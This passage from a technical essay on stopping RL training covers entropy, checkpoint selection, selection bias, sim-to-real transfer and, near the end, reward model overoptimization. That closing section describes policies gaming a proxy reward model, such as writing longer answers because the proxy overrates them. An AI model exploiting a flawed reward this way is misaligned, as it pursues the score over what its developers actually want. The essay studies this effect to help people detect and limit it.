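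A model often stops improving at about the time its entropy runs out, but the loss of entropy may not cause the plateau. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* tests this with three training runs of the model Qwen3-8B. One run used a standard method throughout. The other two received a bonus for higher entropy during the first 500 updates, then trained for another 500 without it. The bonus raised entropy, but once it ended, both runs returned to the accuracy of the standard run and finished no higher.

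This shows that a temporary increase in entropy may not be enough. It is weaker evidence about methods that keep entropy high throughout training. The paper also tested KL-Cov, with mixed results. On Qwen3-8B, KL-Cov averaged 61.1%, compared with 61.9% for the method it was based on. On the smaller Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, it averaged 25.1%, compared with 24.0%.

The paper's own remedy, reward budgeting, changes how strongly success affects training. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and the learner compares them. Most of the methods the paper compares subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation, which makes the contrast between a right and a wrong answer as large when seven answers are right as when only one is. With reward budgeting, the right answers share a single point, so each earns less as the problem gets easier.

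| Right answers out of eight | Contrast between right and wrong, standard method | Contrast with reward budgeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 0.14 |

This amounts to caring more about hard problems. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. Leaving aside some details of the real updates, a small improvement in p counts in proportion to

(1 − (1 − p)⁷) / p

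Under reward budgeting, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time counts as 5.2, and one that it solves 90% of the time counts as 1.1. Both would count as 1 if the learner maximised the average number of right answers. However, reward budgeting skips a problem when all eight answers are wrong. This happens in 92% of attempts at a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, so the method helps little with problems that the model almost never solves.

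The paper added reward budgeting to six training methods on each of the two models and trained every version until its validation accuracy levelled off. Reward budgeting raised the average score over five tests in all 12 comparisons, by 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and by 2.9 to 5.8 on the Llama model. On Qwen3-8B, entropy was generally lower with reward budgeting, so a higher plateau did not require higher entropy.

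Each setting used only one seed, and some of the tests are small. On a test with 30 problems, a gain of 10 points is three problems. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size because all 12 averages rose, but the 12 comparisons are not fully independent because they share training data and tests.

A training run that plateaus later can still plateau at a lower score. Another experiment in the paper varied how strongly training favoured better answers over worse ones. The weakest setting levelled off last but finished with the lowest accuracy.

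To find when these plateaus begin, the paper marks a convergence step on each run using the curve-fitting method described earlier, which works only on finished runs. After that step, the fitted curve can change by no more than 2% of its total range over the next tenth of the run, and can rise by no more than 10% of that range over the rest of the run.

These limits are fairly generous. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, the run can count as converged with 4 points of improvement still to come, about as much as reward budgeting gained in several of the comparisons.

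### Delayed generalization

Sometimes a network performs well on its training examples long before it performs well on new ones. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. In the usual demonstration, a small network trains on part of an arithmetic table. It soon gets those entries right but does little better than guessing on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the others rises sharply.

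The equivalent for a controller would be a drone that practises on ten fixed racetracks and is tested on others. Its score could reach the maximum on the practice tracks while staying low on new ones. A developer who checked only the practice tracks would see nothing left to learn, while checking only the new tracks might suggest that the method had failed.

This delay is probably less likely when a simulator creates a new track for every episode, because memorising tracks then doesn't help. The arithmetic example is therefore more relevant when the learner keeps reusing a fixed set of tracks or recorded data, and it doesn't justify training every controller far beyond its plateau.

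### What to try before accepting a plateau

Checking the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the scores for each part of the task takes almost no computing time, less than any other step. If the learning rate has fallen almost to zero, the plateau needs no more complicated explanation.

To test whether more exploration would end a plateau, the developer can make two copies of the latest checkpoint, increase exploration in one and train both for the same time. The unchanged copy shows whether the score would have risen anyway. In the button task, mixing in 10% random actions gives the learner some practice at skills it lacks. The developer should still test the learner without the random actions, since they can lower the score of a good policy.

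More exploration doesn't always help, and the right amount can be hard to find. Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the training objective. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, while a weight of 0.01 made it grow out of control. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the methods they compared it with.

**Restarts.** Starting again with a new seed costs a full training run, but it can avoid a dead end that continued training can't leave. If each run has a probability q of avoiding the dead end, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

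ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

This comes to 11 runs if q is 25% and 59 if q is 5%. If every run gets stuck in the same place, restarts don't help.

Learners that train a population of policies can restart with a larger one. A larger population can try more varied behaviour, but it takes more computation. If the developer doubles the population three times and trains for the same number of rounds each time, the four runs together take 15 times as much computation as the first. Schaul and colleagues recommend populations that encourage diversity, because the policies that learn fastest at the start can otherwise take over.

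Continuing the same training run is simple but may bring little improvement. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, tripling training from 800 to 2,400 updates added less than 7% of the total improvement. Continuing makes more sense when there are signs of slow progress, as in the button task. It can also work better when combined with other changes. In the Kinetix simulation, for instance, training could usefully continue for much longer with over a million parallel copies.

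Some training objectives set a limit that no amount of extra time can overcome. Developers of language models often penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The best policy under such an objective satisfies

odds of a better answer over a worse one = reference odds × e^(reward difference / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy's odds are 1 to 1,000, the difference in reward is 1 and β is 0.5. The new odds are then only about 7.4 to 1,000, even after unlimited training. To get past this plateau, the developer has to weaken the penalty or replace the reference policy with a more recent one.

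The same penalty hardly matters when β is very small. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* used β = 0.001 with one standard method, and removing the penalty raised average accuracy only from 59.9% to 60.3%.

### Extrapolating the curve to its ceiling

A developer can also fit a curve to the scores so far and estimate where it will level off. This requires almost nothing beyond the scores. Cui and colleagues fitted their entropy formula to the first 36 training steps of a family of models and used it to predict the next 200. Their predictions of final accuracy were typically off by 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

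Extrapolation works less well when the scores are noisy. Suppose three equally spaced scores of the pole-balancing controller are 300, 340 and 360. The gain has halved from 40 to 20, and if it keeps halving, the score levels off at 380. But if the last score had been 370, the gain would have shrunk only from 40 to 30, and the same calculation would give a ceiling of 460. A 10-point difference in one score moves the estimated ceiling by 80 points. Using more scores reduces this problem, but only if the curve has the assumed shape.

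A fitted ceiling also applies only to the method that produced the curve. According to *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Khatri and colleagues fitted such ceilings in a study of how training scales with compute, and two methods had higher ceilings than a third. Cui and colleagues note that their formula may not apply everywhere, because entropy has followed different patterns with other models and other kinds of training data. Fitted ceilings are especially misleading when scores rise in steps, because a curve fitted to one step does not predict the next.

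### Estimating the remaining gap

A developer can search for a better policy directly instead of predicting the score. The simplest way is to train a challenger from the current policy and measure how much it gains. If the challenger gains 30 points, and that gain is larger than the noise, the current policy's optimality gap is at least 30 points. If the challenger doesn't improve, the gap may be zero, or the challenger may be stuck for the same reason as the current policy.

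For systems in which several policies act together, a developer can run a similar test by freezing all but one policy, training that one against the rest and measuring how much it gains. This gain is called the best-response gap. When no policy can gain by changing alone, the group is in equilibrium.

An equilibrium can be a poor result. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. They earn 5 points if both keep left, 10 if both keep right and nothing if they block each other. When both keep left, neither can gain by switching alone, so the best-response gap is zero. But they could double their score by switching together.

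*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in groups of language models that work together. It argues that such groups often have several workable ways of coordinating and nothing that selects one, so during training a group may alternate between them or drift from one to another.

Their remedy adds an entropy term to each model's objective. They prove that if the effect of this term outweighs the models' influence on one another, the group has exactly one equilibrium and training approaches it steadily. This condition also leads to measures of stability that developers can calculate from the models' recorded behaviour.

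A group with only one equilibrium can no longer switch between several. But that equilibrium is for the modified objective, so it may not give the highest original reward. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for large language models, and they treat it mainly as a guide to design. A stable group is therefore weak evidence that little improvement remains.

### Why no wait is long enough

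Suppose a robot earns a reward only for entering the right six-digit code on a keypad, and it tries codes at random. There are a million codes, so each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. After 100,000 attempts, about 90% of such robots would still have a score of zero. Their records would look the same if the keypad were broken and accepted no code.

A longer wait would help with this keypad, but not with one that needs an eight-digit code. For any waiting time, there is some task in which the score stays flat for longer and then rises. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which kind of task they have.

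If the robot's behaviour stays the same, a series of failures limits how likely success can be. After n failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that the probability of success per attempt is below about 3/n, which is 0.003% for 100,000 failures. But if the true probability were at this limit, the robot would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100,000 attempts. Failure throughout the whole run so far therefore doesn't rule out success in an extension of the same length.

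Knowledge of the task can sometimes show whether a score can still rise. Once the pole controller balances for all 500 steps in every possible episode, its return can't rise, because the task allows no higher one. For a finite problem with known rewards and probabilities, the bounds on value iteration limit how much the return can still rise. Most learned controllers have no known upper limit close to their current score, so the developer has to decide whether the chance of a later rise justifies more training.

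## Choosing which version of the policy to keep

A developer who accepts that the score has plateaued still has to choose which checkpoint to keep. A policy can keep changing while its average score stays flat, so checkpoints with similar scores may behave differently, and the behaviour the developer gets depends on when training stops.

### How much changes behind a flat score

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured these changes in programs that learn to play Atari games. Each program estimates a value for every action and picks the action with the highest one. The measure was the share of recorded situations in which the program's pick changed after an update.

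A single update of DQN, a standard learning algorithm, changed the policy's preferred action in about 10% of situations. Schaul and colleagues had informally asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, and the median answer was 1,000. At 10% per update, the preferred action in each situation changes a million times on average over a run of ten million updates. On small problems, value iteration and policy iteration needed only about one change per situation in total.

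The policy kept changing after its performance had levelled off. Late in training, each update still changed the chosen action in about 5% of situations, even in *Pong*, where the policy was arguably already optimal. If each update affected a random 5%, the chosen action would change at least once in more than half of all situations within 14 updates.

Many of these changes are probably harmless, because where the paddle moves in *Pong* often doesn't matter while the ball is far away. Most of the changes, however, were between actions with different effects, not between buttons that do the same thing. The changes became much rarer when the program could adjust only a linear function instead of a deep network. This fits the earlier point that correcting one of a network's estimates shifts others too.

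A developer can't simply suppress the policy's rapid changes during training, because they help the program explore. Performance often collapsed when Schaul and colleagues removed both these changes and the deliberate random actions.

### What one more update can do

A change in behaviour matters more when it also changes the return. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied this in simulated walking robots. They took ten checkpoints from each of 20 runs of three popular algorithms, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind the grasping policies. From each checkpoint they made 1,000 separate single updates, each with a different batch of data, and recorded the return of every resulting policy.

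Policies with similar average returns after the update differed greatly in how widely those returns spread. To measure the bad outcomes, Rahn and colleagues calculated

left-tail probability = P( return after the update < ½ × the most common return )

For some policies, this was as high as roughly 10%. The failing policies usually earned rewards at the same rate as the successful ones until a sudden misstep, after which the robot fell or got stuck. In one task, a policy with many failing neighbours had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable. Another policy with a similar return but few failing neighbours walked upright and sometimes more slowly.

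Ilyas and colleagues showed that too few test episodes can make a learning curve look jagged. That can't explain these results, because the policies and the simulated physics were deterministic and every episode began from the same position. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023) links some training failures to fractal return landscapes, which stay jagged however closely one zooms in.

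The effect of a single update still matters after training stops, because the last checkpoint is the result of one. If 10% of updates lead to a collapse, a developer who stops at a preset step has about a 10% chance of keeping a collapsed policy. Rahn and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity could also cause trouble when a policy moves from simulation to a real machine, but they did not test this.

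In one tested remedy, the learner estimates what the worst returns would be after one more update before it accepts the current one. It rejects the current update if those returns would be clearly lower than before. Within 40 updates, this reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary training did. However, the learner has to test many policies for every update it considers.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, propose a cheaper method. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the average return. They replaced it with one that predicts a whole range of possible returns. Where that range has heavy tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are relatively common, the learner reduces its estimate of an action's advantage. They then measured the standard deviation of returns after one more update, averaged over ten seeds:

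| Simulated robot | Standard PPO | PPO that rejects bad updates | PPO with the penalty on heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty cut the spread by 75% on Walker2D while the robot's return stayed about the same, but it increased the spread by 56% on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues think the method helps when the critic poorly predicts how much returns vary. The correlation between the critic's variation and the actual variation was 0.20 on Walker2D and 0.74 on HalfCheetah, which fits their explanation, but four tasks are too few to confirm it.

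The numbers are also in each task's own reward units, so a spread of 799 on Walker2D and 106 on Ant doesn't mean that Walker2D is about eight times as unstable in practice.

### How far a policy can be moved before it fails

A developer can also test how much a policy tolerates random changes to its parameters. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, shift the parameters of each network layer in a random direction by a fraction ε of the layer's overall size. They define the neighbourhood width as the value of ε at which half of the shifted policies no longer solve the task.

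Policies trained with evolution strategies had the widest neighbourhoods, wider than PPO's in every comparison. This makes sense because evolution strategies test many randomly shifted copies of a network and move it towards the better ones, so a policy that works only at exact parameter values scores badly.

A policy with a wide neighbourhood can have a lower return. On HalfCheetah, PPO and its relatives reached higher returns than evolution strategies, and Nisioti and colleagues suggest that the best solutions there are finely tuned. They wanted to explain how well a policy adapts when its task changes, so they didn't test whether wide neighbourhoods make policies more reliable in use.

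The measure could still help a developer choose between two checkpoints with equal scores. Suppose two pole-balancing policies both score 480, but after random shifts of 5% to their parameters, 90% of the first policy's copies still balance the pole and only 40% of the second's do. The first is the safer choice if the developer has to convert the network to lower-precision numbers for a small onboard computer, since the conversion slightly changes every parameter. The developer would need to test separately whether it also copes better with wind or a worn motor.

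### A smooth loss can hide a jumping reward

Some controllers learn by copying an expert instead of by trial and error. In behaviour cloning, the simplest version, a network learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. The training loss measures how far the network's actions are from the expert's. Developers often watch this loss because they can calculate it without running the controller.

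The loss can be almost useless for choosing a checkpoint. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), Block, Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert that controlled a simulated two-legged walker. The validation loss fell smoothly while the reward fluctuated, sometimes by more than 50% of its maximum between neighbouring updates that changed the loss by less than 1% of its range.

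The experiment was designed to make the task as easy as possible. The learner had 900 expert episodes of 1,000 steps each, the simulator had no randomness, and the network was large enough to represent the expert exactly. The swings continued even when the learner received new expert episodes at every step, so a shortage of data was not the cause.

The loss measures error one action at a time, in situations that the expert reached. When the network controls the walker itself, a small error puts the walker in a slightly different position, from which it takes the next action. If the deviation grows by only 1% per step, it becomes about 21,000 times as large over 1,000 steps. Each training update uses a small random batch of data, so it changes the network slightly at random. These changes are too small to affect the loss much, but they can determine whether the walker falls.

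Lowering the learning rate quickly or using larger batches reduced the swings but slowed training. Averaging the parameters over time worked better. After each update, the developer calculates

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × latest parameters

where γ is a small number, and uses the averaged network as the policy. Training continues from the latest parameters as usual, so the average doesn't interfere with it. This is known as an exponential moving average. In every setup Block and colleagues tried, it substantially reduced the swings, and it never made performance worse. The problem was also milder for some simulated robots, including a four-legged one and a humanoid.

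A simple model shows why averaging can help so much. Suppose a walker has one parameter and falls whenever it is more than 1 unit from its ideal value. If training leaves the parameter normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 1, about 32% of checkpoints fall. The average of ten independent checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.32, so it falls only about 0.2% of the time. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the developer has to average over a longer stretch of training to get the same benefit.

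### The last checkpoint, the best one or an average

Keeping the last checkpoint, as Degrave and colleagues did with their tokamak controller, requires no extra tests. The main risk is that the last update was a bad one. Lowering the learning rate towards zero reduces this risk, and it made the swings in Block and colleagues' experiments smaller towards the end of training. Rahn and colleagues nevertheless advise against simply deploying the final policy.

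Keeping the checkpoint with the best score protects against a late collapse. If the pole controller scores about 480 on thirty checks and then 60 on the last, the developer would prefer one of the earlier versions. Prechelt's stopping criteria also keep the best version. For a controller, how well this works depends on how precise the scores are, and testing every checkpoint takes time.

Averaging the parameters of policies takes very little computation, but it may not produce a useful policy, because two networks can behave the same way with very different parameters. Rahn and colleagues tested this by mixing pairs of policies in various proportions. Mixtures of policies from different runs often had very low returns. Mixtures of policies from the same run almost never did, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two.

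A developer should average only checkpoints from one run, and even this may not be safe if the behaviour changed completely during the run. Nisioti and colleagues describe populations in which different members solved different tasks, and the average of their parameters solved none of those tasks.

There is less evidence from real robots. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared 11 pairs of imitation policies for a low-cost robot arm, each with one policy trained with averaging and one without. For most pairs, averaging made no difference to the arm's success. In two pairs, the arm started moving in 12 of 20 trials with averaging and 2 of 20 without. But Cowling trained the policies in each pair separately and tested them on different days, so the difference may come from variation between training runs.

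A network made by averaging checkpoints is also a new policy, so its developer has to test it rather than rely on the checkpoints' scores.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score introduces selection bias. Suppose training has levelled off and 50 checkpoints all have a true mean return of 350. The developer scores each on ten episodes whose returns have a standard deviation of 100, so each score has a standard error of 100/√10, or about 32. The scores then differ only by chance, and the developer picks the checkpoint that chance favoured most.

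The highest of 50 independent values from a bell curve lies 2.25 standard deviations above the mean on average. The winner's score is therefore too high by about

2.25 × 100/√10 ≈ 71

The developer would typically see a score of about 421 for a policy whose true mean is 350. The overstatement depends on both the number of checkpoints and the number of test episodes:

| Equally good checkpoints | Overstatement with 10 episodes each | Overstatement with 100 episodes each |
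|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 12 |
| 10 | 49 | 15 |
| 50 | 71 | 22 |
| 500 | 96 | 30 |

Testing fewer checkpoints helps surprisingly little. Even with only five candidates, the overstatement is still about half as large as with 50.

Scoring the winning version again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new score removes the upward bias. With 100 fresh episodes, the new score has a standard error of 10. Averaging it with the old score would bring back part of the bias.

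Using the same starting positions for every checkpoint makes the comparison fairer, since no checkpoint gets an easier set. The winner's score is still biased, because the winner may be the policy that happens to suit those positions, so the final score has to come from new ones.

Choosing by score still helps despite the bias. Suppose the checkpoints' true means have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will then score about 84 points above the average checkpoint, but its true mean will be only about 24 points above average, less than a third of the apparent improvement.

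A developer can find a better policy by holding a run-off, in which the five highest-scoring checkpoints each get 100 fresh episodes. The winner will be about 35 points better than the average checkpoint, but its run-off score will still be about 6 points too high because the developer has again picked the highest of several noisy scores. The policy therefore needs a third set of episodes, which an acceptance test can provide, before anyone relies on its score.

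Published results can contain the same bias. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared six ways of training robot arms from recorded data. They tested each checkpoint in 50 simulated trials and averaged the highest success rates from three training runs. In the experiments without camera images, each run had 40 checkpoints. If all 40 had a true success rate of 50%, the highest measured rate would be about 65% on average.

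The real bias is probably smaller, because early checkpoints tend to be worse and are unlikely to be selected. Mandlekar and colleagues also state that they report the best rate, and applying the same procedure to every method makes the comparison fairer. But someone who trains one of these policies and keeps the last checkpoint shouldn't expect to match the published figure.

Nisioti and colleagues avoided this bias when they compared learners that train populations of policies. They averaged the members' parameters and tested the resulting policy instead of reporting the best member. This can understate a learner's performance, since the averaged policy may perform well below the best member when the population is varied.

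### Choosing without running the robot

Testing many checkpoints is easy in simulation but slow on a real robot. Fifty checkpoints with ten 30-second trials each would take more than four hours, not counting the time spent resetting objects. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of how imitation learning improves with more data, points out that if a loss calculated from recordings predicted success, developers could choose checkpoints and set stopping rules without using the robot.

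Mandlekar and colleagues found that validation loss is a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. According to Cowling's summary of their work, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50% to 100% worse than the best one. A policy that performs 100% worse never succeeds, even though the same run produced one that did.

Offline reinforcement learning offers another signal. Like behaviour cloning, it learns from recordings, but it also uses rewards to estimate the value Q(s,a) of each action. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a rule for conservative Q-learning (CQL), whose training objective pushes up the estimated values of the recorded actions. The average of these estimates should rise at first and start falling when the learner overfits. If it does, the rule is to keep the checkpoint where the average peaked before overfitting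 began.

The rule needs no robot trials, but it relies on the learner's own estimates and on how this particular method works. It also can't help if the run produced no good policy. In Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments with human demonstrations, CQL often did badly even with the best checkpoint. It succeeded 5% of the time at placing a square nut on a rod, compared with 84% for the best imitation method.

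Cowling tested offline scores on a real robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of imitation policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and kept another 25 demonstrations for validation. He then compared the policies' errors on these 25 with the results of 930 robot trials.

Among policies trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds, the validation error did not predict success. When the number of demonstrations also varied, a lower error went with more success for each kind of policy, with rank correlations from −0.23 to −0.88. (A value of −1 would mean that the policy with the lowest error always succeeded most often.) But the number of demonstrations alone would have produced correlations about as strong, because more demonstrations both lowered the error and raised the success rate.

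Comparisons between different kinds of policy were even more misleading. With 200 demonstrations, policies with lower validation errors tended to succeed less often. The one with the lowest error, a version of the Diffusion Policy method, succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. Part of this reversal arose because Cowling scored some policies on longer sequences of actions than others, and actions further ahead are harder to predict.

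The most common failure was that the arm never moved, which happened in 96% of trials with that version of Diffusion Policy and 47% with SmolVLA, a pretrained model. A validation set made of demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their 10 trials, yet their validation errors differed by only about 1%.

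Validation error predicted success much better in trials where the arm moved. Among those trials for SmolVLA, its correlation with success was −0.81. A developer with many candidate policies could therefore start by running each one on the robot for a few seconds and discarding those that don't move the arm. The validation error may then help to decide which of the others to test first, although most of its predictive value could again come from the number of demonstrations.

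Cowling also scored 700 checkpoints saved during training. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the validation loss was lowest at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose to between two and five times that value. Meanwhile, the error in the actions the policies produced stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. These networks learn to repair recorded actions that the training program has deliberately corrupted. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the loss measures how well the networks make these repairs at every level of corruption, not how good the final action is.

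Ordinary early stopping on this loss would have kept the first checkpoint every time. Cowling's comparison with robot trials covers only the final checkpoints, so it can't show how much worse the first ones would have been. He cites an earlier simulation experiment in which Diffusion Policy's success rate improved while its validation loss rose. To settle the question for a real robot, someone would have to test the intermediate checkpoints on it too, as *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* recommends.

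## Stopping when the score is only a stand-in for the goal

A robot arm's validation error is a proxy, a score that developers use in place of their real goal. The return a policy earns in a simulator is also a proxy if the policy will run a real machine. When a learner optimises a proxy, the score can keep improving after real performance has begun to fall. When that happens, a developer who waits for the score to level off will stop training too late, however precisely they measure it.

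### Why scores from the training simulators are too high

Nobody knows the exact mass, friction and motor strength of a real robot, so developers often train a policy on many versions of a simulator with different values, a method called domain randomization. Let J(θ) be the average return of the policy with parameters θ over all possible versions. The developer can sample only n versions, so the learner instead maximises Ĵₙ(θ), the average return over those n versions.

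Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show that the best score on the sample is, on average, at least as high as the true optimum:

E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] ≥ max over θ of J(θ)

To see why, take the truly best policy, θ*. In any sample, the highest score is at least the score of θ*, because θ* is one of the policies the learner could have chosen. The score of θ* averages J(θ*), the true optimum, over all possible samples, so the highest score must average at least J(θ*).

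Muratore and colleagues call the difference the simulation optimization bias. It arises from the same selection effect that inflates the best checkpoint's score, but here training selects from all the policies the network can represent. Running more test episodes in the same n simulators would not remove the bias.

Their example is a passenger in a catapult, who may be on Mars or on Venus. The passenger wants to fly as low as possible and can change only how far the spring extends. The height of the flight is

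h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg)

where θ is the chosen extension, k the spring's stiffness, x its pre-extension, m the mass and g the planet's gravity. If θ equals x, the passenger stays on the ground. But x is 0.5 metres on Mars and 1.5 metres on Venus, so no setting suits both planets. With a 70% chance of Venus and the paper's values for stiffness and gravity, the best compromise is about 1.25 metres, which gives an average height of 30 metres.

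Suppose the passenger doesn't know the odds and chooses the setting that works best on a random sample of planets:

| Planets in the sample | Average height in the sample | Average height the setting really gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 64 m |
| 2 | 16 m | 46 m |
| 30 | 29 m | 31 m |

With one planet in the sample, the passenger finds a setting that looks perfect but is on average twice as bad as the best compromise. With 30 planets, Muratore and colleagues put the bias at 0.9 metres. The chosen setting is also about 0.9 metres worse than the best compromise, so the passenger flies almost 2 metres higher than the sample suggests.

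### Training until the estimated gap is small

Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because that would require the true optimum. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the policy's optimality gap and stop when an upper limit on it is small enough. Their algorithm, Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA), works as follows:

1. Sample a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
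2. Sample fresh simulators and train a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times, with new simulators each time.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in that reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. Subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
4. If a difference is negative, the reference did worse than the candidate and is no use as a standard. Use another reference policy that does better in that simulator, or set the difference to zero if there is none.
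5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average difference.
6. Stop if the bound is no higher than a threshold β. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and return to step 1.

The references have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison and the candidate did not. The estimated gap therefore tends to be too large, which makes the rule conservative. In the catapult example, Muratore and colleagues added a random error to the chosen setting to mimic an imperfect learner. With 30 planets, the estimated gap was about 5.0 metres and the true gap was about 4.2 metres. But in some of their 100 runs, the estimate was lower than the true gap.

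SPOTA calculates the upper bound with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by resampling. It draws a random set of the same size from the measured differences, with repeats allowed, and takes the mean. After doing this 1,000 times, it finds the value that 5% of these means fall below. The bound is

2 × (mean of the measured differences) − (that 5% value)

If the measured differences average 40 points and 5% of the resampled means fall below 34, the bound is 46. With a threshold of 50, training would stop.

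The method takes a lot of computation because each round requires 21 training runs, one for the candidate and 20 for the references. The paper's settings start with five simulators for the candidate and one for each reference, so only a fifth of the sampled simulators help to train the policy that the developer will use.

### What happened on the real machines

Muratore and colleagues tried SPOTA on two laboratory machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the centre. The Cart-Pole is a physical version of the pole-balancing task, and a separate controller first swings the pole up. They did all the training in simulation, using PPO.

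Each step earned at most 1 point, and episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps on the Ball-Balancer and 2,500 on the Cart-Pole. The thresholds of 50 and 60 points were therefore about 2.5% of the highest possible return, or around 6% when rewards are discounted by the paper's factor of 0.999. The final bounds were 46.4 and 55.1 points, respectively.

Each policy then ran 40 times on the real Ball-Balancer and 10 times on the real Cart-Pole. Policies that PPO had trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, failed in all but two trials on the Ball-Balancer and in every trial on the Cart-Pole, although they had solved both tasks in simulation. The SPOTA policies mostly succeeded, and so did policies from EPOpt, a method that also randomizes the simulator but doesn't have this stopping rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence for randomization but only weak evidence for the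 stopping rule. A direct test would compare the candidates that SPOTA rejected in early rounds with the one it accepted, on the same hardware.

SPOTA's guarantee covers the average loss over simulators from the same distribution, with roughly 95% confidence. It depends on several assumptions:

- The real machine has to behave like one of the simulators in the distribution, which Muratore and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee. On the Cart-Pole, every policy showed a larger gap between simulation and reality. They blame effects that their simulator left out, such as the heavy wear on a plastic gear.
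- The reference policies have to be close to the best possible. A reference that starts from the candidate may get stuck in the same place, like the challenger described earlier.
- The 95% applies to a single check, but SPOTA checks after every round.

The difference between simulated and real scores varies from policy to policy, so developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) tested policies for several robot tasks in 4,096 randomized simulations and then on hardware. Several methods did well in simulation but failed to transfer reliably. Many policies that did transfer had a higher success rate on the real robot than in simulation, because the randomization had made the simulated tasks unusually hard.

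### Overoptimizing a learned reward

Even a perfect simulator doesn't help if the reward is wrong. Many goals, such as a helpful answer or a comfortable ride, are hard to write as a formula. Developers can instead ask people which of two results they prefer and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The policy then learns to maximise the reward model's score.

Random reward errors that average zero do little harm. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that they make the updates of a basic learning method noisier but do not bias them. More episodes reduce the noise. The errors of a trained reward model are more dangerous because they are consistent. If the model overrates long answers, the policy learns to write longer ones.

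Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy models on its choices. As they trained a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization.

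They measured how far training had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the original, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to the same answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting level when d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4.

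Without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. A run whose gold score peaked after 1,000 updates would then lose its entire gain by about update 2,700. Because the proxy score would still be rising, a plateau rule based on it would let the run continue.

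Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score then follows d × (α − βd). They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Penalizing the divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

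These curves don't tell a developer when to stop a new run, because fitting α and β requires gold scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the number of comparisons M, which the developer does know. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√( the smaller of K and ln M )

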